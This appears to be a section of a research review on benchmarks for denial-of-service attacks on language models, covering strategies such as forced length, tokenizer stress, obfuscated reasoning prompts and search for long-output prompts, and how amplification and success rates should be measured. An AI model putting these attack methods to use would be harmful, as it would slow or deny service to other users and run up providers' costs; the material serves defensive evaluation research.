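| Strategy | What the request calls for | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
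| Explicit forced length | A stated, very large amount of text | 10.0% | 28.0% | 78.3% |
| Tokenizer stress | Text that takes up unusually many tokens | 12.0% | 36.3% | 61.0% |
| Quote | A long public-domain work, word for word | 5.0% | 80.5% | 62.3% |
| Infinite generation | Text without a stopping point | 10.0% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| Recursive details | A list with several layers of detail per item | 1.0% | 0.8% | 24.3% |
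| Change forms | An existing text in another format | 6.0% | 39.3% | 69.5% |
| Implicit large enumeration | Every member of a vast category | 73.0% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Roleplay simulation | A long exchange between characters | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Stepwise explanation | Every step of a long procedure | 2.0% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary prompts | Everyday questions and tasks | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

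All nine models wrote longer answers to these prompts than to ordinary ones. Answers reached the 5,000-token cap most often with explicit forced length and tokenizer stress prompts. Implicit large enumeration had less effect, mainly because the models tended to give short refusals.

Several models, including GPT-5, produced answers that the judge classed as refusals even though they ran close to the cap. Some of these answers began by declining and then went on at length. The judge may have classed others as refusals because, under its instructions, a partly fulfilled request counts as one. When a request calls for far more than 5,000 tokens, an answer that reaches the cap can only fulfil it in part. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and found high agreement.

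The fixed thresholds mean different things for different models. *BenchOverflow* reports that ordinary prompts rarely exceed any of them, but this cannot be true of GPT-5 at 1,000 tokens. Its answers to ordinary prompts averaged 1,933 tokens. If a share p of them exceeds 1,000 and none exceeds 5,000, then

1,933 ≤ 1,000 × (1 − p) + 5,000 × p

so p must be at least 23%. Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens on the same prompts. An answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore short for GPT-5 and more than three times the usual length for Claude Sonnet. The cap also limits the possible amplification factor to 2.6 for GPT-5 and 16 for Claude Sonnet. Part of the difference may be hidden reasoning, since the token counts for commercial models come from the providers and *BenchOverflow* does not separate reasoning from visible text.

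The cap may also make the results look more repeatable than they are. For most models, the four runs of each prompt produced answers of similar length, which the researchers take as a sign that overflow is reliable. But two runs that hit the cap are recorded as the same length, even if one would have stopped at 5,100 tokens and the other at 50,000. Results varied more between models. The lengths of answers to the same prompts correlated at around 0.7 between the two Llama models but at only 0.23 between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so even a closely related model can be a poor guide to which prompts will work.

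A long answer to these prompts is also not clearly a failure, since someone who asks for thousands of items and gets them has received what they asked for. The ordinary prompts do not call for long answers, so they cannot show whether a model distinguishes attacks from legitimate requests for long texts. A set of such legitimate requests would show this. Without one, a high cap-saturation rate could mean either that a model wastes resources or that it follows instructions well.

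The researchers tested one countermeasure, adding a reminder to be concise to every prompt. It shortened answers for most models and strategies but had less effect on tokenizer stress. On ordinary prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer fell from 647 to 51 tokens, and the share of fully correct answers fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. GPT-5's answers became about 30% shorter with no loss of quality. These tests all used prompts written without the reminder in mind, so they do not show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

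### NaturalSloth

NaturalSloth (Chen and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) also uses plain-language prompts, but the tasks are deliberately impractical and pointless. People wrote a first set covering several categories of attack. A group of cooperating language models then expanded it, with the aim of keeping the malicious intent while varying the content. Chen and colleagues found that the prompts consistently led to excessive output on a wide range of commercial and open models, and that existing defences had significant limitations.

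Using pointless tasks avoids some of the ambiguity in *BenchOverflow*, because a short reply or a refusal is clearly better than a long answer that nobody could use. However, a model could learn to refuse absurd requests and still write far too much in response to sensible ones.

NaturalSloth's prompts worked even better with jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what it would normally refuse. *BenchOverflow* excludes jailbreaks, but its refusal rates suggest why they might help. When a model refuses nine out of ten requests of a certain kind, an attacker can gain a lot by getting past the refusals.

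Neither test set measures harm to benign users. *BenchOverflow* records only the number of tokens, although it cites slower service for other users as one reason to study overflow. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that only lengthen outputs are largely ineffective against modern serving systems, so a model's score on such a test may be a poor predictor of whether the service would stay up.

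### How often a model runs on

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that a model answers a randomly generated prompt with at least 20,000 tokens. A hand-picked set of prompts cannot show how rare such long answers are outside that set. Their method, RareTrap, converts a list of random numbers into a prompt of about 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small separate model. The conversion is the same for every model under test, so all of them face the same distribution of prompts.

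Such answers can be so rare that simple random sampling would need a huge number of queries. RareTrap therefore works in stages. It keeps the tenth of the prompts with the longest answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of those, and repeats the process until enough answers reach the threshold. The estimated probability is

p ≈ 0.1^k × n / N

where k is the number of completed stages and n of the N prompts in the last set reach 20,000 tokens. If 300 out of 1,000 prompts do so after two stages, the estimate is 0.1² × 0.3, or 0.3%.

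Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found excessive resource use in all of them. They caution that the probabilities are meant for controlled comparison, not for estimating how often the problem occurs in real use. The prompts are strings of mostly unrelated tokens, which few people would type.

Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, tested how much the estimates depend on that choice in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*. They kept the procedure but used a language model to turn the random numbers into much more natural text. GPT-5.4 was about 40 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 20,000 tokens with the original prompts, but the two models' probabilities were within a factor of 1.6 of each other with the more natural ones. The risk estimates from the original prompts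 were too high for most models but too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model GPT-OSS-20B.

A different set of prompts can thus remove almost all of the difference between two models, even with the same threshold and search procedure. The same could happen with *BenchOverflow* or NaturalSloth, whose prompts are based on assumptions about what an attacker might ask.

### Probes in security scanners

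Companies can check their own applications with a security scanner, a program that sends test inputs, called probes, and reports weaknesses. Giskard's *Denial Of Service*, part of the documentation for one such scanner, describes two probes for resource use. Both come under "unbounded consumption", a category in the security organisation OWASP's list of top risks for language model applications.

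The general DoS probe tests whether an application can be led to write excessively long answers or use too much computation. The other probe, for applications based on reasoning models, compares response time and token count for ordinary questions with those for obfuscated versions that require an extra reasoning step. The idea resembles Zhu and colleagues' ExtendAttack. The comparison is better matched than the one in *BenchOverflow* because each obfuscated question has an ordinary counterpart.

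Giskard counts "significant performance degradation" on the obfuscated questions as a vulnerability but sets no numerical threshold. Depending on the threshold a tester chooses, o3 could fail against ExtendAttack on short programming problems but pass on competition mathematics, where the amplification factor was lower. Response times on a live service also vary with traffic, so a tester would need to repeat the measurement to judge whether an obfuscated question caused a slow answer. Token counts are less sensitive to traffic.

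## Why is there no standard benchmark?

Two surveys from 2026 attribute the lack of a standard benchmark to disagreement about what to measure. Gu and colleagues find no common threat model, meaning a description of an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resource limits. Studies leave these points unspecified or define them in incompatible ways. Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers have long compared attacks under the same limit on how much an attack may alter the picture, but there is no equivalent convention for attacks that increase a model's work.

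Gu and colleagues also find no agreed measure of success. Some papers report seconds, others energy, arithmetic operations, crash rates or how much traffic a server can still accept. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar mix of metrics and inconsistent terminology in research on language models.

These findings describe the disagreement but do not explain why it has lasted. Researchers in neighbouring fields also once used incompatible tests but now share benchmarks. Either denial-of-service tests are harder to standardise, or fewer people have seen a need to standardise them.

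### Comparison with jailbreak benchmarks

Jailbreak research is the closest comparison. According to *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), HarmBench brought clearer threat models and scoring, while JailbreakBench emphasises executable attacks and a fixed test set-up. A judge, often another language model, decides whether the attack succeeded. It needs only the request and the answer, so the result doesn't depend on which GPU produced the text or how busy the server was.

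Fang and colleagues had AI agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into working programs, eight of them using only the text of the original paper. They then reran each attack under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. The success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by 20 points at most. These figures make the reproductions look slightly more accurate than they were, because the agents made a second attempt when a result was more than 10 points too low but not when it was too high. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same set of requests and the same judge.

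Nobody appears to have built a shared test program for denial-of-service attacks. The closest work is Li and colleagues' retest of Engorgio, but they used a different cap and success rule, so their much lower result does not show that the original result was wrong. A shared program would have kept both settings the same.

Jailbreak benchmarks also have problems. Fang and colleagues note that new attacks appear faster than engineers can add them to benchmarks, and that datasets and judging rules still vary between papers. But researchers who disagree about whether a jailbreak worked can at least examine the same answer from the model.

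A judge often cannot tell from the answer alone whether a DoS attack has succeeded. An obvious loop is easy to recognise, but overthinking is harder to judge. Five thousand tokens may be reasonable for a difficult proof but too many for a simple sum, so the judge would have to know how many the task needed. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the judge cannot see the excess. Gu and colleagues add that a hard but legitimate problem can use the same resources as an attack.

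### One attack, different systems

The harm also depends on the system around the model. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for a request that passes through several stages, one after another. If an attack multiplies the duration of one stage by A, and that stage normally takes up a share f of the total time, then

total time under attack / normal total time = 1 + f × (A − 1)

Suppose an application takes 4 seconds to respond, and the model spends 3 of them generating text. An attack that triples the generation time raises the total to 10 seconds. With the same model and prompt, the user gets an error if the application times out after 8 seconds, but a slow answer if it times out after 15.

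This dilution can be large. SlowTrack, an attack on the camera software of self-driving cars, slowed the object-tracking stage about 454-fold on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28-fold. By the formula, tracking would normally take about 6% of the total time.

Server load can magnify an attack's effect. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack that causes a system to pass more of its inputs to a cloud server. It increased demand on the server only 2.16-fold. But when the server was close to capacity, the attack raised the 99th percentile of benign users' waiting times (the wait that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on the pattern of request arrivals. A benchmark that reported a single slowdown for GateDrain would have to specify that pattern.

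Harm to a service has no standard score because it depends on hardware and load. Output length also lacks a standard score, but hardware and load don't explain why, since a token count doesn't depend on the machine's speed. *BenchOverflow* and RareTrap both count tokens without any information about the provider's hardware. Researchers could agree now on a common set of tasks and a cap for these counts, even if they left the effect on other users to a separate test.

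Research on object detectors suggests that common tests would change how effective published attacks appear. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose work Gu and colleagues review, re-examined four published attacks that produce huge numbers of false detections to overload a later filtering step. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the detector. Each of three defences removed all four attacks' effect on the number of detections left after filtering.

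Gu and colleagues object to that measure because it counts the candidates that leave the filter, while the computation depends on how many enter it, so even a careful comparison can measure the wrong thing. They found only isolated attempts to reproduce other kinds of latency attack, one of which could not reproduce the original sponge-example results.

### Obstacles to testing real services

Outside testers can see little of how a commercial service runs. Other requests on the same machine slow each generation step, but testers can count only their own tokens. If an answer arrives late, they cannot tell whether the prompt, other people's traffic or a change to the scheduler caused the delay. Zhang and colleagues note that research concentrates on a small set of open models and that commercial systems remain harder to study systematically.

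Commercial providers can also replace a model, lower a cap or add servers without notice, so a researcher who repeats a test a few months later may in effect be testing a different service. Researchers can avoid this by running an open model on their own machines. They can then control and publish every setting, but the results may not apply to a provider with different hardware and far more users.

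Live tests also raise an ethical problem, because a DoS attack on a shared service succeeds only if other people get slower answers or errors. A successful jailbreak, by contrast, produces harmful text that the tester can delete. Sending one long request at a time will probably bother nobody, but it cannot show whether a larger attack would deny service. Terms of use commonly forbid disrupting a service, so a larger test may also require the provider's permission.

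Another worry is that attackers could use published prompts. Manu and colleagues withheld their most effective ones for this reason. Jailbreaks raise the same worry, yet JailbreakBench still makes executable attacks a central feature, so this can only be part of the explanation. The worry may matter more for denial of service because an attacker can send a working prompt repeatedly, and each copy adds to the load.

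Long answers are also slow to generate. Manu and colleagues' 1,000 runs with RL-GOAL on Llama 2 7B took about 80 hours in total, compared with 11 hours for the runs without a prefix. A jailbreak judge can often decide after a few hundred tokens, but someone measuring output length has to wait until the answer ends or reaches the length cap.

Running a benchmark is affordable if the cap on answer length is low. *BenchOverflow*'s tests of its nine strategies produce 32,400 answers. With a cap of 5,000 tokens per answer, the total is at most 162 million tokens, which would cost $1,620 at an assumed price of $10 per million. With a cap of 65,000, the maximum would be 2.1 billion tokens and about $21,000. Cost is therefore more of an obstacle to testing with realistic caps than to having a benchmark at all.

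### What OWASP, NIST and MITRE provide

Security organisations could settle some of the disagreement by defining the threat and a test for it. So far they have mostly supplied names.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. Its examples include floods of input, unusually demanding queries, denial of wallet, and copying a model by collecting its answers. A single score for the whole category would therefore combine slow service with model theft. The entry lists 15 countermeasures, among them rate limits, timeouts and "reasonable size limits" for inputs, but doesn't define a reasonable size. It does not explicitly recommend a cap on the length of answers, and it contains no test procedure.

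OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, unbounded consumption has risen from tenth place to sixth. The entry now centres on the imbalance between what an attacker spends and what the computation costs the victim. OWASP no longer considers limits on the number of requests sufficient, and calls for controls that count tokens, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. Checking that these controls exist does not show how much damage an attack can still do despite them.

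According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of each entry's weight, and data on real incidents accounts for the rest. The new rank therefore does not measure how common the attacks are.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a broader taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks on machine learning into those on predictive AI and those on generative AI. Its index lists energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI, which includes image classifiers. For generative AI, which includes chatbots, the availability category contains data poisoning and two forms of prompt injection. An attack like Engorgio would have to go under prompt injection, together with attacks that work quite differently.

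Vassilev and colleagues intend the NIST taxonomy as a common language for later standards and practice guides, and its use is voluntary. Gu and colleagues adopt its distinction between attacks on availability and attacks on correctness, and call the 2023 edition "definitional only".

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, separates these attacks by purpose. *Denial of AI Service* covers attempts to degrade or shut down a service, either with a flood of requests or with inputs that require heavy, useless computation. *Cost Harvesting* covers attempts to run up the victim's bill, for example with many cheap queries, a few expensive ones, or prompts that make agents waste resources.

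A tester who has only prompts and token counts cannot see the attacker's purpose, and MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* entry also lists delays and outages as possible effects. One long answer could therefore count as either cost harvesting or denial of service. MITRE defines both techniques but sets no test for them. Vendors can write their own tests, as Giskard did for OWASP's 2025 category, but each vendor then decides what counts as a failure.

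### Why outage reports seldom settle the matter

Researchers could reproduce a well-documented attack on a real service, but public reports rarely contain enough detail. Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's disruption in January 2025 to ordinary demand, citing only a post on Binance Square, a social platform run by a cryptocurrency exchange. DeepSeek itself restricted new registrations on January 27 and blamed large-scale malicious attacks.

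Both explanations may be correct, since a service that is short of capacity is easier to overload. In its notice, DeepSeek did not say whether the attackers had sent a flood of requests or sent requests that each took a lot of computation, so the episode is weak evidence about attacks that lengthen a model's output under either explanation.

To tell an attack from ordinary demand, an investigator would need records of which accounts sent the requests, how long the answers were and how long answers to similar requests usually are. Outsiders have none of these records. Even the provider may be unable to tell an attack from a burst of difficult problems.

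An attack is easier to attribute when the intruder changes something other than the traffic. OWASP's 2025 entry describes a 2023 incident at the software company Sourcegraph as manipulation of API limits and a DoS attack. Sourcegraph used its account records to trace a surge in use to a leaked administrator token, with which someone had raised the usage limits. But the case concerned how much use the limits allowed, so it provides little evidence about whether a prompt can exhaust a server.

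Collections of incidents have a similar gap. For the 2026 list, OWASP's team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These databases record problems that somebody has identified and reported, so an unexplained slowdown is unlikely to appear in them. Good defences can also keep the numbers low. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone, but the team kept it in first place, partly because it believes defenders stop many attacks before they become public incidents. Attacks on capacity could be rare in the records because they seldom happen, because caps stop them, or because nobody recognises them.

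### Are caps and billing enough?

Some people may see no need for a DoS benchmark because they regard excessive output as an efficiency problem that providers already know how to contain. They have a good case. An output cap limits the work a request can cause whether or not the sender is malicious, so the provider does not have to detect the attack. Charging by the token makes the sender pay for a long answer, and a quota restricts what each account can use. Wang and colleagues' finding that longer outputs alone do little harm to modern serving systems also supports their view. Gu and colleagues likewise favour enforcing limits over trying to recognise malicious inputs.

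A cap on output length has to leave room for legitimate work. If a model may write 65,000 tokens and its answers usually have 500, an attacker can still increase the length 130-fold. A much lower cap would cut off users who need a long report or a long chain of reasoning. Their requests would finish quickly, so a test that measured only waiting times would show an improvement. Billing deters attackers only if they are the ones who pay, and they don't pay when the decoy is in a document that somebody else's application retrieves.

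Limits on each account also do not cap the total load. Gu and colleagues describe a defence against GateDrain that gave each source a budget and prioritised logged-in clients. It protected those clients, but an attacker with many identities could still send a large amount of work in total. Adding a limit on all traffic from clients who had not logged in cut the 99th percentile of benign waiting times from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the server then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from those clients, up from 2.8%. The system was not a chatbot, so these figures do not apply to chatbots, but an operator who sets a global token budget faces the same trade-off between shorter waits and more rejected requests.

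Zhang and colleagues also argue that much of the research on shorter output aims to reduce the average length of answers to ordinary prompts, whereas an attacker looks for the prompts that use the most resources. A method that halves the average may leave the longest answers as long as before. Much of the effort that could have gone into a security benchmark has therefore gone into measuring average length. To find out whether caps on output length are enough, a tester would have to lower the cap until the attack no longer affected other users, then count how many legitimate answers the cap cut short.

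## How should amplification and success rate be calculated?

Gu and colleagues give an exact definition of the amplification factor in their September 2026 survey. For an attack input x and a cost M, such as tokens, seconds or joules,

amplification factor = M(x) / median of M over the benign inputs matched to x

The matched inputs run on the same model and hardware as the attack, with the same decoding settings, batch size and number of simultaneous requests. They also come from the same kind of task and are normally similar in length. Taking the median keeps one benign input with unusually low resource use from skewing the result. If the attack edits an existing prompt, as ExtendAttack does, the denominator is the resource use of the unedited prompt.

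ReasoningBomb's headline figure of 286.7 is an output-to-input ratio, not an amplification factor in this sense. The attack drew only 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries did.

Even a correct amplification factor is hard to interpret without the normal value it is measured against. DeepSloth, one of the attacks in the survey, targets image classifiers that normally finish early on easy pictures. In a system split between a small device and a cloud server, it raised the average response time to about 11 milliseconds on each of two sets of pictures. The normal time was 0.5 milliseconds on one set and 7.4 on the other, so the factors are 22 and 1.5. DeepSloth's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times is a different ratio, which compares the added delay with the attacker's computing time. If the median for benign inputs is zero, the factor is undefined, and Gu and colleagues recommend reporting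 the absolute change.

The choice of reference can also reverse a ranking. On Phi-3, Manu and colleagues measured a mean OGF of 2.70 for RL-GOAL and 1.39 for EOGen, and they describe RL-GOAL as nearly doubling the severity. But RL-GOAL's starting text already averaged 0.66 without a prefix, while ordinary instructions in the EOGen experiment averaged 0.27. Dividing each attack's mean by its baseline gives an amplification of 4.1 for RL-GOAL and 5.1 for EOGen. Neither ranking is reliable, because the sampling settings listed for the two attackers also differ.

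### Rules for the benign reference

Gu and colleagues add three rules, which they find published work often breaks. One is that researchers should never match attack and benign prompts on the quantity under attack. If a prompt elicits 8,000 output tokens and a researcher compares it with benign prompts that also elicit about 8,000, the token factor will be about 1 regardless of the attack's effect, and the latency factor will show only whether each token took longer.

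Researchers also should not count repeated timings of one input as separate attacks. Timing a prompt 100 times shows how noisy the machine is, but not how well other prompts would work. Ten prompts timed 100 times each are a sample of ten prompts. In a test of a shared server, each complete run of the workload counts as one independent observation.

The third rule is that researchers should not present ratios to a fixed reference as a distribution of paired ratios. Manu and colleagues break this rule when they plot each attacked run's time relative to the median time without a prefix. Llama 2 7B's runs without a prefix were not attacked, yet dividing their times by that same median gives a mean of 3.3 and a maximum of 55. The spread in such a plot therefore includes ordinary variation in answer length.

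Real pairs avoid this problem, but the average of their ratios can still mislead. If one question goes from 10 to 100 tokens under attack and another stays at 1,000, the mean ratio is 5.5, but total output grows by only 9%. Publishing the lengths for each pair lets readers calculate both figures.

### Answers cut off by the cap

When every attacked answer runs to the output cap, the amplification factor is simply the cap divided by the benign median:

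| Benign median | Cap of 4,000 tokens | Cap of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 20× | 160× |
| 1,000 tokens | 4× | 32× |

The same attack can thus score from 4 to 160. The factor also exaggerates the difference between the two rows. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the attack adds 3,800 tokens to the short answer and 3,000 to the long one. The extra output is only 21% lower for the long answer, but the factor is 80% lower. Gu and colleagues regard the factor as largely a property of the deployment for attacks that reach the cap.

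If an answer stopped at the cap, only a lower bound on its length is known, and statisticians call that length right-censored. For an operator whose service enforces a 4,000-token cap, 20× is the actual increase in output, but a researcher describing the model itself should write "at least 20×". Leaving out the capped answers would be worse than counting them at the cap, because it removes the attack's strongest results.

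When a token cap cuts off some answers, their mean length is valid only for that cap. The median is unaffected as long as fewer than half of the answers reach the cap. If most benign answers are also cut off, as in Dong and colleagues' test of LLaMA-2-7B, the benign median equals the cap and the ratio of attack median to benign median cannot exceed 1.

A curve showing the share of answers still running at each length avoids most of these problems. If all runs have the same cap, the curve is complete up to that cap. Because a model normally has no information about the cap, one experiment with a high cap also provides the results for every lower one. If Li and colleagues had published such a curve for Engorgio under their 2,048-token cap, readers could have compared the share at 1,024 tokens with Dong and colleagues' result.

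Runs sometimes stop at different points, for example because of a timeout or a lost connection. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, can still produce a curve by counting each answer until it was cut off. It assumes that the interruptions are unrelated to how long the answers would have been. A crash caused by a long answer filling the memory would violate that assumption.

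### What counts as a success?

A success rate requires a threshold, and researchers have chosen very different ones. *ThinkTrap* uses 4,096 tokens as its threshold for excessive output because ordinary prompts rarely produced answers that long. Basing the threshold on benign answers is sensible, but a value chosen for one model and task may not suit another.

The threshold can determine which model appears more vulnerable. When Manu and colleagues ran RL-GOAL, 88.2% of Llama 2 7B's answers had at least 4,096 tokens, compared with 79.4% of Phi-3's. But 36.0% of Llama 2 7B's answers had at least 8,192 tokens, compared with 64.3% of Phi-3's. Researchers who fix the threshold before running the attack can't pick the more impressive result afterwards, and the curve described above shows the results at both thresholds.

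Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a short answer once and an endless one the next time. A success rate may refer to single runs or to prompts that succeeded at least once in n attempts. If each run has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a prompt has a 5% chance of succeeding on each run, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and an 83% chance in 34. Manu and colleagues ran each EOGen prompt ten times but each baseline prompt 34 times. The rates per run can be compared fairly, but comparing each prompt's best run would favour the baselines. Manu and colleagues call the maximum over several runs an optimistic summary and also report rates per run.

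In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise similar comparisons in jailbreak research. They argue that a measured success rate estimates a probability that depends on which requests the attacker makes, what counts as success and what resources the attacker has. Comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-n rate is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, and a larger sample would not fix the mismatch.

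They also tested how temperature affects the success of individual prompts, using 100 harmful requests. The average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but success probabilities became much more varied across prompts. Best-of-n results depend on this variation. Suppose 5% of all runs succeed. If every prompt has a 5% chance, ten attempts will produce at least one success for about 40% of the prompts. If 5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the figure stays at 5% however many attempts are made.

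Intermediate rules have the same problem. Li and colleagues count a prompt as successful if at least 3 of 16 runs reach the cap. Under that rule, a prompt that reaches the cap in 20% of runs would count as a success about 65% of the time. An attacker who pays for every attempt needs to know the per-run rate of 20%.

### Confidence intervals

Manu and colleagues report an OGF of 2.04 ± 1.37 for RL-GOAL on Llama 2 7B, where 1.37 is the standard deviation across runs. With 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is much narrower, about 1.96 to 2.12. This interval treats the runs as independent, which is reasonable because each used a newly generated prefix. But all the prefixes came from one trained network, so the interval does not reflect how much the result might change if the network were retrained.

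For prompts that researchers run repeatedly, the calculation has to allow for the similarity between runs of the same prompt. Manu and colleagues found that runs which reached the cap were concentrated in a small share of EOGen's prompts. If r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same prompt, and each prompt has m runs, then

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

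On Llama 2 7B, EOGen scored 17.4% over 8,630 runs, and random words scored 14.0% over 3,400. If all runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be 2.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Assuming an r of 0.3, the random-word runs provide only as much information as 312 independent runs. The interval then widens to between −0.7 and 7.5 points, so EOGen's lead could be due to chance. Researchers with the raw data can avoid assuming a value for r by resampling whole prompts instead of single runs.

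A rate of zero also needs an interval. None of RL-GOAL's 1,000 runs on Llama 2 13B chat reached the cap, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. If an attacker sent a million requests a day, that rate could still mean about 3,000 capped answers a day.

### Searching for prompts and scoring them

An automated attack tries many prompts and keeps the best. Some of these are better prompts, but others produced long outputs by chance. Reporting the lengths recorded during the search can therefore overstate the attack's strength. Manu and colleagues avoided this by running the saved prompts again.

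Their retest suggests how large the effect can be. During the search, the program archived prompts whose answers had exceeded 8,192 tokens. If the retest used those prompts, each had passed that length at least once before. In the retest on Llama 2 7B, only 4.5% of runs did so, about the same as the 4.6% for random words. On Phi-3 the figure was 25.2%, against 5.2% for random words. The search apparently found effective prompts for Phi-3, but most of those it saved for Llama 2 7B had passed the threshold by chance.

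Testing a selected prompt on fresh runs removes the bias from lucky results, but it does not show whether the prompt works in other settings. Researchers should test a suffix on questions that were not used to tune it, and should support claims about other models with tests on models that were not used in the search. An attacker would send the best prompt repeatedly, so its success rate matters as well as the average over all prompts. Researchers can report both if they choose the best prompt using one set of runs and measure its success rate on another.

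### Long tails

A few very long answers can dominate the mean. The table shows response times that Manu and colleagues reported, first without a prefix and then with RL-GOAL.

| Measure | Llama 2 7B | Factor | Phi-3 mini | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 11.9 → 135.9 s | 11.4 | 24.8 → 267.9 s | 10.8 |
| Mean | 39.8 → 288.9 s | 7.3 | 48.7 → 220.2 s | 4.5 |
| 95th percentile | 177.3 → 652.9 s | 3.7 | 201.7 → 337.0 s | 1.7 |
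| Maximum | 654.3 → 665.0 s | 1.0 | 337.4 → 347.5 s | 1.0 |

The factor for Llama 2 7B ranges from 1.0 to 11.4, depending on the row. The maxima barely differ because a few runs reached the cap even without an attack. All the rows are correct, but they have different uses. The median describes a typical run, while the mean is the right figure for total computing time. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the median together with the 95th and 99th percentiles.

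### Tokens, seconds, joules and dollars

An attack that multiplies the number of output tokens by ten seldom multiplies response time and energy use by ten, because reading the prompt or image takes time and energy regardless of the answer's length. *LingoLoop Attack* reports all three measures for the Verbose Images attack on InstructBLIP. On 200 ImageNet images, the average description grew from 73 to 452 tokens, a factor of 6.2. Response time rose 6.0-fold, from 4.0 to 23.7 seconds, but energy use rose only 4.5-fold, from 357 to 1,612 joules.

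All three factors were lower on the study's other photo collection, MS-COCO, but each additional token took almost the same time and energy in both tests, about 52 milliseconds and 3.3 joules. The factors differ mainly because the attack produced more tokens on ImageNet and the normal descriptions there were shorter. For this model and machine, the time and energy per extra token are therefore more stable than any of the factors.

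Output length can grow much more than response time. In Gu and colleagues' survey, VidDoS, an attack on video models, increased output more than 205-fold but response time only a little over 15-fold. DrainCode, which targets programming assistants that retrieve code, made answers 3 to 10 times as long, while latency rose by 85% and energy use by 49%. Time can also grow faster than the token count, because the KV cache gets larger or the request has to wait on a busy server.

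Some energy figures come from simulations. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) simulated a specialised chip that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. They divided the estimated energy used by that chip by the energy used by one without this feature, and reported how much an attack raised the ratio. They preferred energy to latency because latency is harder to measure precisely and depends on the environment. Ordinary GPU programs generally do not skip multiplications by zero, so a 13% increase in the simulated ratio does not mean that a GPU would use 13% more electricity.

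The bill depends on the provider's prices. Suppose an application sends 10,000 tokens of documents with each question, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. An attack that lengthens the answer from 200 to 4,000 tokens increases the output 20-fold but the price of the request only 2.7-fold. Under a flat subscription, the user's bill does not change, although the provider still has to generate the extra tokens.

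Gu and colleagues recommend reporting a machine-independent measure of work, such as generated tokens, alongside any time measurement. The measure has to count the work that uses the time or other resources. For example, Groundswell, an attack on object detectors, increased the number of candidate objects 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but increased total response time only 2.7-fold. The paper's text gives the increase in candidates as more than 300-fold, which disagrees with its table.

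### Failed and partial reproductions

The most direct challenge to the original sponge examples comes from te Lintelo and colleagues. In one sentence, they say they left the attack out of their comparison because its complete code was not public and they had failed to reproduce the published results. They do not give their measurements or say which models they tried. Their own experiments covered image classifiers, image generators and autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct pictures), but no language models. Their failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence against the roughly 30-fold increases that Shumailov and colleagues reported for translation.

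te Lintelo and colleagues had more success with Sponge Poisoning, a related attack that alters a model during training and whose code is public. In their tests it raised the energy ratio by anything from 0.1% to 38.6%, depending on the model and dataset.

A retest can also find a larger effect. In its original evaluation, Verbose Images roughly doubled InstructBLIP's response time on MS-COCO photographs. *LingoLoop Attack* measured a 3.6-fold increase for the same attack, model and dataset. Differences in hardware, settings or the choice of pictures could explain the gap, and a single retest is not enough to tell which figure is more typical.

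*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis et al., 2025) is the largest independent re-examination. It retests four attacks on object detectors using an evaluation framework called EVADE. The attacks make a detector propose thousands of false bounding boxes, which slows non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes.

Monteuuis and colleagues chose attacks with public code and generated 114 sets of attack pictures. They tested 15 versions and sizes of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, on seven hardware platforms, with three model file formats, three datasets and three defences. The attacks did not produce the latency increases claimed in their original papers, and the delays were short enough for later processing steps to tolerate. Attack patterns meant to work on any picture failed on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes. The attacks still worked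 after a change of file format, and one also worked after conversion to lower numerical precision. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form.

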